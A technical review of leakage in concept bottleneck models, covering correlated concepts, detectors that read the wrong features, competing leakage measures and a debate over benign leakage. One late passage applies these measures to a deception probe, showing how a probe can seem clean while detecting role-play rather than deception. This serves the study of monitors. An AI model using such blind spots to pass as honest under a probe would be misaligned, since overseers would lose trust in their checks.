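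Mahinpei and colleagues conclude from this that leakage may be a problem whatever form the scores take, but Parisini and colleagues hold that a bottleneck with hard scores and independent training has no leakage by construction. The two groups mostly disagree about what "leakage" means. True answers to a hundred questions about where an image lies will locate it fairly well. That information is in the concepts themselves, so it doesn't count as leakage if leakage is defined as information the concepts don't contain. Still, for anyone who wants an explanation from the model, a large set of true but irrelevant concepts is no more helpful than a leaky one.

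The guarantee "by construction" also covers only the label predictor, which under independent training never learns from the encoder's output. The encoder may still detect the wrong thing. If it outputs "striped" whenever an image shows savannah, the hard score indicates whether savannah is present, but the label predictor will use it as if it indicated stripes.

### Detectors that read a different concept

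The standard dataset for studying this problem is CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 112 concepts such as "leg color" and "wing pattern". *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used saliency maps to mark the pixels that most affected a concept's score. For "wing pattern" the marked pixels covered the entire bird, and for "leg color" they missed the leg. Both results appeared in jointly and independently trained models, so pressure from the final task can't be the whole explanation.

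The labels offer a better explanation. In this version of the dataset, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels. Any feature that identifies the species, such as the shape of the head, predicts the leg-colour label as well as the legs themselves do, even when a branch hides the legs. Training on these labels therefore does not particularly favour an encoder that uses the legs.

The paper cautions that saliency methods may be ill-suited to bottlenecks. A more direct test is to remove the part of the image that a concept describes and see whether the concept's score changes. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) erased the bill from a photograph of a bird by hand. The model still predicted with high confidence that the bill was black, shorter than the head and all-purpose in shape. It predicted two of these three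 concepts with high confidence even after the whole head was removed.

Editing photographs by hand doesn't scale, so Heidemann and colleagues also compared a concept's accuracy on two groups of test images: those where the concept and a chosen partner are both present or both absent, and those where only one is present. In the second group, a detector that responds to the partner instead of the concept gives the wrong answer. On the bird data, the accuracy gap widened as the correlation between the two concepts approached 1 or −1. Of roughly 5,100 pairs, 119 had a correlation above 0.6; a typical pair is yellow breast and yellow belly.

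The comparison needs images that show one concept of a pair without the other, and the most strongly correlated pairs have the fewest. On a dataset of German traffic signs, only 18 of 903 pairs had enough such images. For the most correlated of those 18, the digits "1" and "2", the comparison and the erasing test gave conflicting results. The score for "1" was about equally accurate in both groups, yet erasing the 1 from a sign hardly changed that score, while erasing the 2 did. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that the model was also using other features, which comparing two concepts at a time would not reveal.

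### How much correlation it takes

To control the correlation, Heidemann and colleagues generated 10,000 images, each containing two to four solid shapes of six possible kinds, and varied how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces) appeared together. They then tested the encoder on images without the correlation. The torus score stayed accurate throughout, but the icosphere score became less accurate once the correlation reached about 0.9, and at lower correlations when there was less training data. For a model trained on half the data at a correlation of 0.89, accuracy on an ordinary test set, which had the same correlation as the training data, did not reveal the problem.

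At a correlation of 1, the icosphere score was right 43 per cent of the time and the torus score 99.5 per cent. The "icosphere" detector had become close to a torus detector. In each pairing, the concept that is harder to recognise seems to lose accuracy. Rings and cones, which have distinctive outlines, mostly kept their accuracy in every pairing, while cubes and icospheres usually lost theirs. This fits the least-squares probe, where the weight on the confounder grows with the noise in the wanted feature.

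A correlation between two concepts can also reduce accuracy on a third. When cubes always appeared with rings, accuracy on cylinders fell to 77 per cent, although cylinders weren't correlated with either. This is probably because cubes and cylinders share visual features, and the encoder had stopped learning the ones it would have needed to recognise cubes. Training a separate network for each concept raised accuracy on cylinders by 21 percentage points, but barely improved it on cubes.

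To separate the correlated concepts, Heidemann and colleagues gave extra weight in training to images that contain only one of the two shapes. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy on icospheres from 71.9 to 80.6 per cent, and on cubes (here paired with cones) from 75.6 to 83.2. They used weights of 14 and 18. If each shape is in half the images, only about 3 images in 100 contain just one of the two at that correlation, and giving them the same total weight as the rest would take a weight of about 32 per image. A larger weight might not have helped, though, because so few images give the model little to learn an icosphere's appearance from.

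### Features outside the concept's own region

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as a minimal set of features that fully determines it, such as the pixels of the tail for "tail colour". A model respects locality if changes outside that region don't affect the concept's score. The paper treats failures of locality as related to leakage but separate from it, because it uses "leakage" only for information about the final label or the overall data distribution. Under the broader definition, a tail score that contains information about the head is also leaking.

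In one test, body parts in the bird photographs were blacked out one at a time. Hiding the relevant part moved a concept's score by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part moved it by 0.107. The model could still predict the colour of a hidden tail, presumably from the body and head. The pattern was the same when the gap was filled with average colours instead of black. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, the figures were 0.144 and 0.095, so the detectors there depended somewhat more on the objects themselves. This difference would be expected if species-wide labels cause much of the problem with birds, because objects in everyday scenes have to be labelled image by image.

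In another test, Raman and colleagues generated images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shapes were independent, so an encoder could not use one to predict another. They then searched for the change outside a concept's region that would move its score the most. For seven-layer encoders with perfect accuracy, the score could move almost all the way from 0 to 1. This result is more alarming than the previous one but deserves less weight, because neural networks are easy to fool with changes designed for the purpose. When parts of the images were simply masked, hiding the relevant shape moved the score by 0.5 and hiding an irrelevant one moved it by 0.05. Without changes designed to fool it, the encoder apparently relied mainly on the relevant shape.

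Their theorem concerns correlated concepts. Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly, and we want to predict another one, j, from those alone. Call it a clue when one of the known concepts takes a value that fixes the value of j with probability at least 1 − α, and suppose each clue turns up in at least a share β of the images. With s clues, there is a predictor for j that uses only the other concepts and has an error of at most

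α + (1 − β)^s.

The predictor uses whatever clue is present in an image to predict j. The first term of the error bound covers misleading clues, and the second covers images with no clue. With ten clues that are 95 per cent reliable and each appear in 30 per cent of images, the bound is 0.05 + 0.028, or about 8 per cent. The predictor would therefore seem to detect j fairly well without using the direct evidence for j.

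The second term requires clues that occur independently. Ten clues that always appear in the same images count as only one, which raises the bound to a useless 0.75. Yellow breasts and yellow bellies are nearly a single clue, so a list of 112 bird concepts provides fewer than 112 independent clues.

Raman and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a dataset of fruit that includes cherries but no strawberries. "Red fruit" and "circular fruit" then coincide, so one detector can serve for both. The theorem proves only that the lazy predictor exists. Whether training produces it depends on factors the theorem doesn't cover, such as how hard the concept is to see. The more combinations of concepts the training data contained, the less the encoder's score for a concept varied among images with the same value for that concept.

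A model can use correlated concepts without learning how they are related. In a companion paper, *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik found that leading concept-based models fail to capture these relationships and have unstable concept representations. An analyst therefore can't rely on a leaky score to show which other concepts contributed to it.

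### Four causes in the design of the model

Correlated labels are a property of the data, but leakage can also come from how developers build and train the bottleneck. Parisini and colleagues identify four such causes, using their own leakage scores in tests on synthetic data and photographs of birds and skin lesions.

**Weak concept supervision**, which in joint training means a small λ, can also let extra information through the bottleneck. In Mahinpei and colleagues' example with the missing concept, the bottleneck was more accurate than its two concepts alone allowed when λ was 0.1 or less, and it lost accuracy when λ was large. The usual λ for the bird data, which Koh and colleagues chose, is 0.01.

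**Over-expressive scores.** The more values a score can take, the more information it can carry besides the concept. In the example with three concepts, unbounded outputs passed on more of this extra information than probabilities did. Concept embedding models give each concept a vector, which can carry even more.

**Missing concepts.** In the example with x, y and z, the two named scores revealed more about z when the concept for z was left out. This may be the hardest cause of leakage to avoid, since experts can rarely list everything that is relevant to an answer. Espinosa Zarlenga, however, defends leakage in concept-based models.

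**Too simple a label predictor.** This is the least intuitive of the four, because developers choose a simple label predictor, often a single linear layer, to make the model easier to interpret. Suppose the correct answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts, a and b, is present, and all four combinations are equally common. No linear rule applied to the true concepts gets more than three of the four combinations right. Under joint training the encoder can make up for this by adjusting its scores:

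| Concepts present | Score for a | Score for b | Sum | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | No |
| a only | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.44 | Yes |
| b only | 0.45 | 0.99 | 1.44 | Yes |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | No |

The linear rule "yes if the sum is above 1.3" is now always right. Every concept prediction is still correct when rounded at 0.5, so concept accuracy is perfect. But the score for a is 0.99 when b is absent and 0.55 when b is present. The score now partly indicates whether b is present, but a user who saw 0.55 would read it as uncertainty about a.

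The causes also interact. Those adjusted scores increase the concept loss, so a larger λ would discourage them, and rounding would make them impossible. A developer who did both but kept the linear rule would have a model that is wrong on a quarter of the inputs, which would at least show that the label predictor was too simple.

### Gender in photographs of everyday actions

Most of these experiments use toy data or bird species, where leakage harms no one. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) uses about 20,800 photographs of people doing 200 activities, such as frying or pedaling. Some activities appear more often with men and others with women. A bottleneck should help because the classifier receives only scores for concepts such as "a kettle" or "a whiteboard", not the image of the person's face.

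The study measured bias amplification, which is how much better one can guess a person's gender from the model's answers than from the true labels, once random errors have made the labels as inaccurate as the model. An ordinary network on the same image features scored 8.68 per cent with an accuracy of 44.1 per cent, while the bottleneck scored 8.19 per cent with an accuracy of 41.5 per cent. Passing the features through a layer of object concepts, such as kettles and whiteboards, removed almost none of the bias.

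Some of the concepts are openly gendered, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", and a model that uses them isn't leaking. So Tong and colleagues removed the most biased concepts and retrained the label predictor, but fairness did not improve. They infer that the new model was still getting information about gender from the remaining concepts. When they trained a bottleneck to predict gender directly, its ten strongest signs of a man included "clay", and its ten strongest signs of a woman included "a goal".

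The way this bottleneck gets its scores makes such a result likely. A language model proposed close to 2,000 phrases, and CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, scored how well each phrase fits each image, so no person labelled the photographs for these concepts. Each score measures how closely CLIP's vector for the image lines up with its vector for the phrase. With enough phrases, the scores together determine the image's vector almost completely, including any information about gender. The random concepts for handwritten digits worked the same way. In one photograph of frying, 332 concepts contributed to the answer. The strongest, including "a stove" and "a kitchen", were sensible, but the 307 weakest added up to about as much as the top eight. Keeping only the top 25 changed the answer from "frying" to "cooking".

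Keeping only the highest concept scores for each image and setting the rest to zero lowered bias amplification to 7.84 per cent and raised accuracy to 43.4 per cent. Tong and colleagues then added adversarial debiasing, in which a second network predicts gender from the model's answers and training penalises the model when the prediction is correct. This lowered bias amplification to 6.29 per cent, 28 per cent below the ordinary network. More than half of this improvement doesn't depend on the bottleneck, because the same debiasing took the ordinary network from 8.68 to 7.21 per cent. The debiasing also requires gender labels for the training images, so it works only against a leak the developer already knows about.

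## Measuring how much has leaked

Developers can't detect a leak from concept accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 each score falls.

Suppose the concept "bone spur" agrees with the task label "severe arthritis" in 75 per cent of x-rays, and half the x-rays are severe. A jointly trained encoder might produce these scores:

| Bone spur | Severe arthritis | Share of x-rays | Score for "bone spur" |
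|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | 37.5% | 0.95 |
| Present | No | 12.5% | 0.65 |
| Absent | Yes | 12.5% | 0.35 |
| Absent | No | 37.5% | 0.05 |

Every score is correct when rounded, so concept accuracy is 100 per cent. But each of the four score values occurs with only one severity, so the score is enough to determine the severity exactly. Knowing whether there is a bone spur removes 0.19 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about severity. Knowing the score removes the full bit, and the extra 0.81 bits are leakage.

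*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case with real photographs. The PartImageNet dataset has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, and a classifier that receives the true concepts gets about 12 per cent of the images right. Bottlenecks with hard scores classified 9 or 10 per cent of the images correctly, while those with soft scores or concept vectors reached 71 to 75 per cent. Concept accuracy was 98 or 99 per cent for all of them.

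### Information beyond the true concept

Parisini and colleagues define the concepts-task leakage (CTL) of concept i as

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ;y)/H(y)),

where ĉᵢ is the model's score for the concept, cᵢ is its true label and y is the answer to the task. The first fraction is the share of the uncertainty about the answer that the score removes. The second is the share that the true concept removes. For the bone spur, H(y) is 1 bit and CTL is 1 − 0.19 = 0.81.

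A negative difference means the encoder has learned the concept poorly. The formula sets negative differences to zero, which prevents a poorly learned concept from cancelling another concept's leak when the scores are averaged.

Interconcept leakage (ICL) does the same for a pair of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

The first fraction is the mutual information between the two scores, normalized by their entropies. The second is the same quantity for the true labels.

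The subtraction is needed because accurate scores for correlated concepts should be correlated too. If two balanced concepts agree in 90 per cent of images, their true labels share 0.53 bits, and so do the outputs of two perfect detectors. Without the subtraction, those detectors would appear to leak. The purity score in *CBM-Bench* is likewise lower for perfect detectors if their concepts are correlated, because for each true concept it takes the agreement of the best-matching score and subtracts that of the second-best.

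Both leakage scores, CTL and ICL, reach their maximum of 1 in the earlier example where the answer is yes if exactly one of two concepts is present. Neither true concept alone helps to predict the answer, and the two are independent. But each adjusted concept score takes a different value for each of the four combinations, so either one determines both the answer and the other concept score.

A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, which can hide a serious leak in one of them. If one concept out of 112 has a CTL of 0.81 and the rest have none, the average is 0.007. CTL also depends on the number of possible answers. With 200 equally common bird species, H(y) is 7.6 bits, so 0.81 bits of leakage gives a CTL of only 0.11.

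ICL values are also hard to compare between papers because the formula varies. Parisini and colleagues divide the information shared by the predicted scores, and that shared by the true labels, by their respective entropies and then subtract. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) subtracts first and then divides by the entropies of the predicted scores. Suppose two scores have 2 bits of entropy each and share 0.7 bits, and the true labels have 1 bit each and share 0.53. Subtracting first gives (0.7 − 0.53)/2 = 0.085. Dividing first gives 0.7/2 − 0.53/1 = −0.18, which is set to zero even though the scores share more information than the labels do.

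Parisini and colleagues use the scores to compare models and don't set a threshold for acceptable leakage. They count one model as leakier than another if both scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. If one score is higher and the other is lower, their criterion doesn't determine which model is leakier.

### Tests against interventions

Parisini and colleagues checked whether the scores detect real differences by comparing them with intervention performance. They intervened on every concept and recorded how far the model's accuracy fell below that of the same kind of label predictor trained on true concepts. A model that depends on leaked information should do badly, because the interventions remove that information.

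They picked three pairs of models with nearly identical concept and task accuracy. In the most extreme pair, trained on generated images of three-dimensional shapes, both models had perfect concept and task accuracy. When every concept was corrected, one model's task accuracy stayed perfect and the other's fell by 67 percentage points. In each of the other two pairs, one model lost nothing, while the other lost 14 points in one pair and 30 in the other. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in all three pairs.

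For bottlenecks with hard scores, neither CTL nor ICL differed significantly from zero. This is mainly a check on the estimates, because if a hard score always matches the true label, the two terms in each formula are equal and the result must be zero.

A broader test used many models on six synthetic datasets and measured how strongly each leakage score correlated with the accuracy lost under intervention. It also included the oracle impurity score (OIS), an older measure.

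| Dataset | Correlation among true concepts | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy (tables of numbers) | Weak | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy | Strong | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites (flat shapes) | Weak | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites | Strong | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes (solid shapes) | Weak | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes | Strong | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

CTL outperforms OIS on all six datasets, but ICL does slightly worse than OIS on three of them, even though Parisini and colleagues conclude that both of their scores outperform it on every dataset. All three measures do worse when the true concepts are strongly correlated, which is a problem because correlated concepts are a main reason to look for leakage. One possible explanation is that correlated concepts leave less room for excess shared information. If two balanced concepts already share 0.53 bits,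 their ICL can't be above 0.47.

The correlations may also overstate how well the scores measure leakage. The models differed in λ, the weight on the concept loss, and a small λ tends to increase both leakage and the accuracy lost under intervention. Any measure that rises as λ falls would therefore show some correlation with the lost accuracy.

Intervention performance is an imperfect standard. Parisini and colleagues say that good performance doesn't rule out leakage. They also say that poor performance always means leakage, which seems too strong. Suppose one concept determines the answer but is so hard to see that the encoder gets it right only 60 per cent of the time. The encoder detects a second concept perfectly, and that concept agrees with the answer 75 per cent of the time. A label predictor trained on the encoder's hard scores will follow only the second concept. Correcting both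 concepts then leaves accuracy at 75 per cent when 100 is possible, although nothing has leaked.

The second half is well supported. Espinosa Zarlenga shows that several models designed to let extra information through respond to interventions at least as well as models with very little leakage. Interventions also don't reveal which concept is leaking, and testing them in different orders takes a lot of computation when there are many concepts.

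### Impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the oracle impurity score in 2023. It involves training small classifiers to predict each true concept from each concept score, then comparing their AUROCs with those of classifiers that take the true concepts as input. Like ICL, it accounts for correlations in the labels.

In Parisini and colleagues' tests, the score was too noisy to distinguish the leakier model from the cleaner one in any of the three pairs. On hard bottlenecks, where it should have been close to zero, it was about as high as on models with heavy leakage. This is probably because the formula squares the differences between AUROCs, so chance variation between classifiers always adds to the total. The formula also leaves out the task, so the score can detect extra information about the answer only if that information also helps to predict a named concept.

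A companion measure, the niche impurity score, covers information about a concept that is spread across the scores of several others. Parisini and colleagues found that it was very high for hard bottlenecks and tended to fall as leakage rose. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites low values of both impurity scores to show that its training method reduces leakage, but this evidence is weak if Parisini and colleagues are right.

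### Conditional information

Another approach is to measure what the scores add for somebody who already knows the true concepts:

I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c).

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer once the true concepts are known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the scores are known too. In the bone-spur example the two terms are 0.81 and 0 bits, so the result is the same as CTL.

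The two measures differ when a score has lost some information about its own concept, because CTL subtracts the loss from the gain. If the "bone spur" score tracked a narrowed joint space instead, and narrowing predicted severity just as well as bone spurs do, CTL would be zero. The conditional measure would still be positive as long as narrowing adds information about severity that bone spurs don't provide.

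Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate the conditional quantity with decision trees. They first fit a tree to the true yes-or-no concepts, which sorts the examples into groups called leaves. They then check whether the concept probabilities can divide a leaf further, and count the reduction in entropy as leakage. In the bone-spur example, the leaf "present" contains three severe cases for every mild one, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. Splitting the leaf at a score of 0.8 separates the severe cases from the mild ones perfectly, so the leakage is 0.81 bits.

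A tree has the advantage of showing which cases a leak affects. However, Ragkousis and Parbhoo set a minimum number of examples per leaf, so leakage confined to a few cases may not show up. Within each leaf, they use probabilities only for the concepts that led to it, so they don't measure leakage through any other concept's score.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates the same quantity from two classifiers. One predicts the answer from the true concepts alone, and the other from the true concepts and the scores. The estimated leakage is the first classifier's average log-loss minus the second's. In the bone spur example, the lowest possible log-loss is 0.81 bits for the first classifier and zero for the second.

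Makonnen and colleagues tested this on generated data, using some features to produce the true concepts and others to contaminate the scores. As they moved features from the contaminating group to the concept group over 30 steps, the estimated leakage fell in nearly every configuration. This shows that the estimate moves in the right direction, but not that its size is right. Leakage itself cannot be negative, yet some estimates were, often with random forests and rarely with XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence.

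This estimator uses all the scores together, so it can detect information that no single score fully reveals. CTL uses one score at a time, so it would understate a leak spread over two scores, like the one in Mahinpei and colleagues' example with a missing concept.

But the conditional measure can also miss leakage completely. If the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present, the true concepts determine the answer, so the scores can add nothing. The measure is then zero for the same bottleneck that gets the maximum CTL and ICL. It detects only information that is missing from the whole set of concepts, even when each score contains a lot of information about the other concepts.

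### Tests that don't estimate information

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels contain no information about the image or the answer, and retrains the model. If the model still predicts the answer better than chance, the information must have got through some other way. The paper found no leakage in its own model but strong leakage in a label-free bottleneck, whose label predictor could recover the class from graded concept scores.

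Retraining on shuffled labels shows what information an architecture can leak, which may differ from what the original model learned. Shuffling also breaks any link between a concept and its confounder, so an encoder that learned to detect savannah instead of stripes from the original labels could pass the test.

Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a metric called irrelevant concept contribution. They treat leakage as occurring when decisions don't rest on relevant information, and report that bottlenecks can match the best image classifiers on common datasets using only relevant concepts that count in favour of the answer. The metric addresses cases like the frying photograph, where hundreds of weak concepts contributed to one prediction. It seems less suited to the bone-spur example, because bone spurs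 are relevant to arthritis, so a test of relevance alone would miss the 0.81 bits that the bone-spur score shouldn't contain.

A low leakage score can also mean that the model's prediction doesn't depend on the concept scores. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated CTL and ICL for four kinds of bottleneck. Three had CTLs between 0.05 and 0.11, while the fourth, ECBM, had a CTL of 0.0017 and an ICL of zero because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Concept embedding models, which pass a vector for each concept to the label predictor, can have the same problem. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) could not reconstruct such a model's predictions from the concept scores it shows to users, because the missing information was in the vectors.

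### Estimates and true labels

Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information from nearest neighbours, roughly by checking whether examples with similar values of one variable also have similar values of the other. This is practical for single numbers, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions even the nearest examples are far apart, so the estimate is unreliable without a great deal of data. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that concept representations are usually high-dimensional, so researchers have to use estimates or proxies.

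Most tests of these measures used synthetic data, where the experimenter controls how much leaks. Alshami and colleagues calculated CTL on three real image datasets and found almost no leakage in hard bottlenecks and more in soft ones. They suggest that the soft models' high concept accuracy limits their leakage. But the bone-spur example shows that a model can predict concepts accurately and still leak, and on PartImageNet the soft models' task accuracy was about six times what the true concepts allow.

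All the information measures also depend on which labels count as true. The species-wide labels in the CUB bird dataset give each species its own combination of concepts, so the true concepts determine the species and the conditional measure is zero whatever the model does. CTL is almost as limited for hard scores. Each true label already carries as much information about the species as a yes-or-no label with the same split can, so a hard score can carry more only if it is more evenly split between yes and no.

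A detector that looks at the wrong part of the bird can therefore pass a leakage test. Saralajew and colleagues trained encoders that compute each concept score from a small patch of the image. When all birds of a species shared the same concept labels, the encoders often computed the scores for body, wing and tail concepts from the head.

CUB also has annotators' labels for each individual photograph. Saralajew and colleagues found that these agree with the species-wide labels for only about 82 per cent of image–concept pairs. A classifier given the individual labels identifies the species 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with over 70 per cent for common bottleneck models. Measured against the individual labels, the bottleneck models appear to have a great deal of extra information.

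Some of that may not be leakage, because only one person labelled each photograph, and some labels are wrong. Suppose a concept always matches a balanced yes-or-no answer, but annotators get the concept wrong in 10 per cent of images. Their labels carry 0.53 bits of information about the answer. A perfect detector's output carries 1 bit, so its CTL is 0.47 even though it has learned only the concept. Label-free bottlenecks have no true labels to compare with, so *CBM-Bench* evaluates them in other ways, such as by measuring how much the image regions that activate a concept vary in appearance.

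The same difficulty affects probes. An analyst can adapt ICL by comparing a deception probe's score with the true label for role-play. But if all the deceptive replies in an audit set are role-play and none of the honest ones are, the deception label already provides the full 1 bit of information about role-play. A probe that detects only role-play then has no excess information, so its measured leakage is zero. On a test set where role-play is equally common in both classes, the same probe has an excess of 1 bit.

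Building such a test set requires knowing which replies are deceptive, and people don't agree on how to label a concept such as "intent". An analyst can still measure how much an intent score reveals about role-play, but not how much of that overlap belongs to intent itself. Suppose the score and role-play share 0.53 bits. If intent is defined so that it is independent of role-play, all 0.53 bits are leakage. If it is defined so that the two agree in 90 per cent of replies, and each occurs in half of them, the concepts themselves share 0.53 bits and the score has no measurable leakage.

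## Whether leakage has to be removed

Most researchers who measure leakage want developers to remove it. Espinosa Zarlenga argues in a 2026 position paper that developers should learn to control it instead, and that some of it is worth keeping.

The position paper sorts the usual objections to leakage into three claims. One is that leakage makes interventions unpredictable, because overwriting a score also erases any other information the score carries. In the bone-spur example, a mild case with a bone spur gets a score of 0.65 and a severe one gets 0.95. A radiologist who confirms the bone spur by changing 0.65 to 1 erases the hint that the arthritis is mild, and the model may now classify it as severe.

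Another claim is that the explanation leaves out part of the model's reasoning. The model appears to infer severe arthritis from a bone spur, when the bone-spur score actually encodes the severity. The remaining claim is that leakage can be unsafe, because the extra information may be a shortcut, such as the type of scanner, that predicts severity at one hospital but fails at the next.

Espinosa Zarlenga disputes the claims about interventions and explanations, but accepts the worry about shortcuts as legitimate and doesn't try to rebut it, arguing that all neural networks learn shortcuts. That is true, but a concept bottleneck can show a doctor a shortcut labelled as a clinical finding, which an ordinary network doesn't do.

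### Incomplete lists of concepts

The defence of leakage starts from the fact that concept lists are usually incomplete. A list is complete if I(Y;X|C) is close to zero, meaning the image X adds almost no information about the answer Y once the concepts C are known. Even when experts know which concepts a task needs, annotating them is expensive. Lists written by language models don't solve the problem, since bottlenecks built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

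To show how much accuracy a model can lose without leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga kept a random quarter of the concept groups in the CUB bird data, which left 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck, which leaks very little, then identified the species 47.6 per cent of the time. A hybrid bottleneck, which adds 500 unlabelled activations to the 22 concept scores, reached 73.3 per cent. The label predictor needs information that the concepts don't contain to be that accurate, and the position paper's broad definition counts any such information as leakage.

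### Benign leakage

The argument then turns to what kind of leakage to allow. Espinosa Zarlenga splits each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into a part that stands for the concept, C̄ᵢ, and a residual, Rᵢ. An intervention changes only C̄ᵢ. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)
Localization: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ)

R stands for all the residuals, and the subscript −i for all concepts except i. Sufficiency means the residuals supply everything about the answer that the named concepts leave out. Localization means C̄ᵢ gives the label predictor as much information about the answer as the true concept would. If a residual contained a second copy of the concept, C̄ᵢ would add no information and localization would fail.

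Read literally, localization also rules out some models it should allow. In Mahinpei and colleagues' example with a missing concept, the answer is yes if at least two of x, y and z are positive, but only x and y have labels. An ideal model would keep z in a residual and out of the scores for x and y. But the sign of x carries 0.31 bits about the answer given y alone, and 0.5 bits given both y and z. The two sides of the condition differ even though the model has duplicated nothing, so the definition works better as a statement of intent than as a test.

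To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = E[task loss of f(g(x | C := c))].

This term is the average error in the final answer when every concept is set to its true value c but the residuals still come from the image. A weight λ_int determines how much the term counts. As the weight grows, the result approaches independent training.

The position paper proves that minimising L_int achieves sufficiency. If an intervention replaces the concept parts and leaves the residuals alone, the lowest possible loss is H(Y|C,R), which equals H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C). Training can't change H(Y|C), so it can lower this minimum only by raising I(Y;R|C), the information about Y that the residuals add to the concepts.

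The proof assumes that interventions are already localized, and it doesn't show that the label predictor will use the concepts. If the residuals encode the label, L_int is at its minimum and correcting a concept doesn't change the prediction. This can happen in practice when there are few examples. Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75 per cent of the residual activations when training on a dataset of scenes with 717 classes and about 20 images per class, to stop the residuals from memorising the images.

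The paper hypothesizes that localization occurs because neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions first, and using a true concept supplied during training is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. In an experiment that supports this, Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network with no concept loss and overwrote 22 neurons in its second-to-last layer with true concept values while training with L_int. The network learned to respond to corrections made through those neurons. When they were not overwritten, the neurons also predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81, although they had not been directly trained to do so.

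### What the hybrid model shows

Without the extra term, some leaky models, including the large hybrid model, hardly responded to interventions on the reduced bird data. With the term, the hybrid model became more accurate as concepts were corrected, and it remained more accurate than the independent bottleneck. So leakage doesn't always ruin interventions.

The location of leaked information matters because correcting an ordinary soft score erases the information leaked through it. On an animal dataset, with only 9 of its 85 concepts, jointly trained bottlenecks with soft scores trained with L_int were more accurate than the independent model before any corrections, but their accuracy fell with corrections. A hybrid model keeps its 500 extra activations however many corrections are made.

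Espinosa Zarlenga replies to the claim about explanations with measures that researchers already use. The hybrid model's concept scores had an average AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.939 for the independent bottleneck. Both models have linear label predictors, so their five largest weights for each species can also be compared. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, and a hybrid model trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent one.

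Neither result shows that the explanation covers the reasoning. The bone-spur score leaks 0.81 bits even though it would have a perfect AUROC, since every x-ray with a bone spur scores above every x-ray without one. The comparison of weights leaves out the other 517 inputs, whose combined effect could be large, as it was for the 307 weakest concepts in the photograph of frying. The extra activations also have no fixed range, so one with a small weight can still have a large effect. Something outside the 22 concepts must account for much of the hybrid model's nearly 26-point advantage.

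Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a partial explanation is still useful, and that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. The second claim seems wrong. If a model computes its answer only from 22 hard scores, those scores completely explain its prediction, even when the prediction is wrong, though they can't explain why the bird belongs to its true species.

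The position paper also says it is unclear under which definition of interpretability a leaky model is less interpretable. Debot and Marra (2025) give such a definition in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. They study side channels, which are routes, such as the 500 extra activations, that let information bypass the named concepts. They call a prediction "representation interpretable" if it comes only from units that humans can interpret, and "functionally interpretable" if the last step is simple enough to follow. A model that puts the answer into one unlabelled neuron and reads it off with a linear layer is functionally interpretable but not representation interpretable.

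Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the prediction stays the same when the side channel no longer depends on the input. If disabling the 500 activations reduced the hybrid model's accuracy to the independent model's 47.6 per cent, at least a quarter of its predictions would have to change, so its score could be at most about 0.74. Debot and Marra point out that making a model use its concepts more is a weaker requirement than making it rely less on the side channel. Good intervention results show only that a model meets the weaker requirement.

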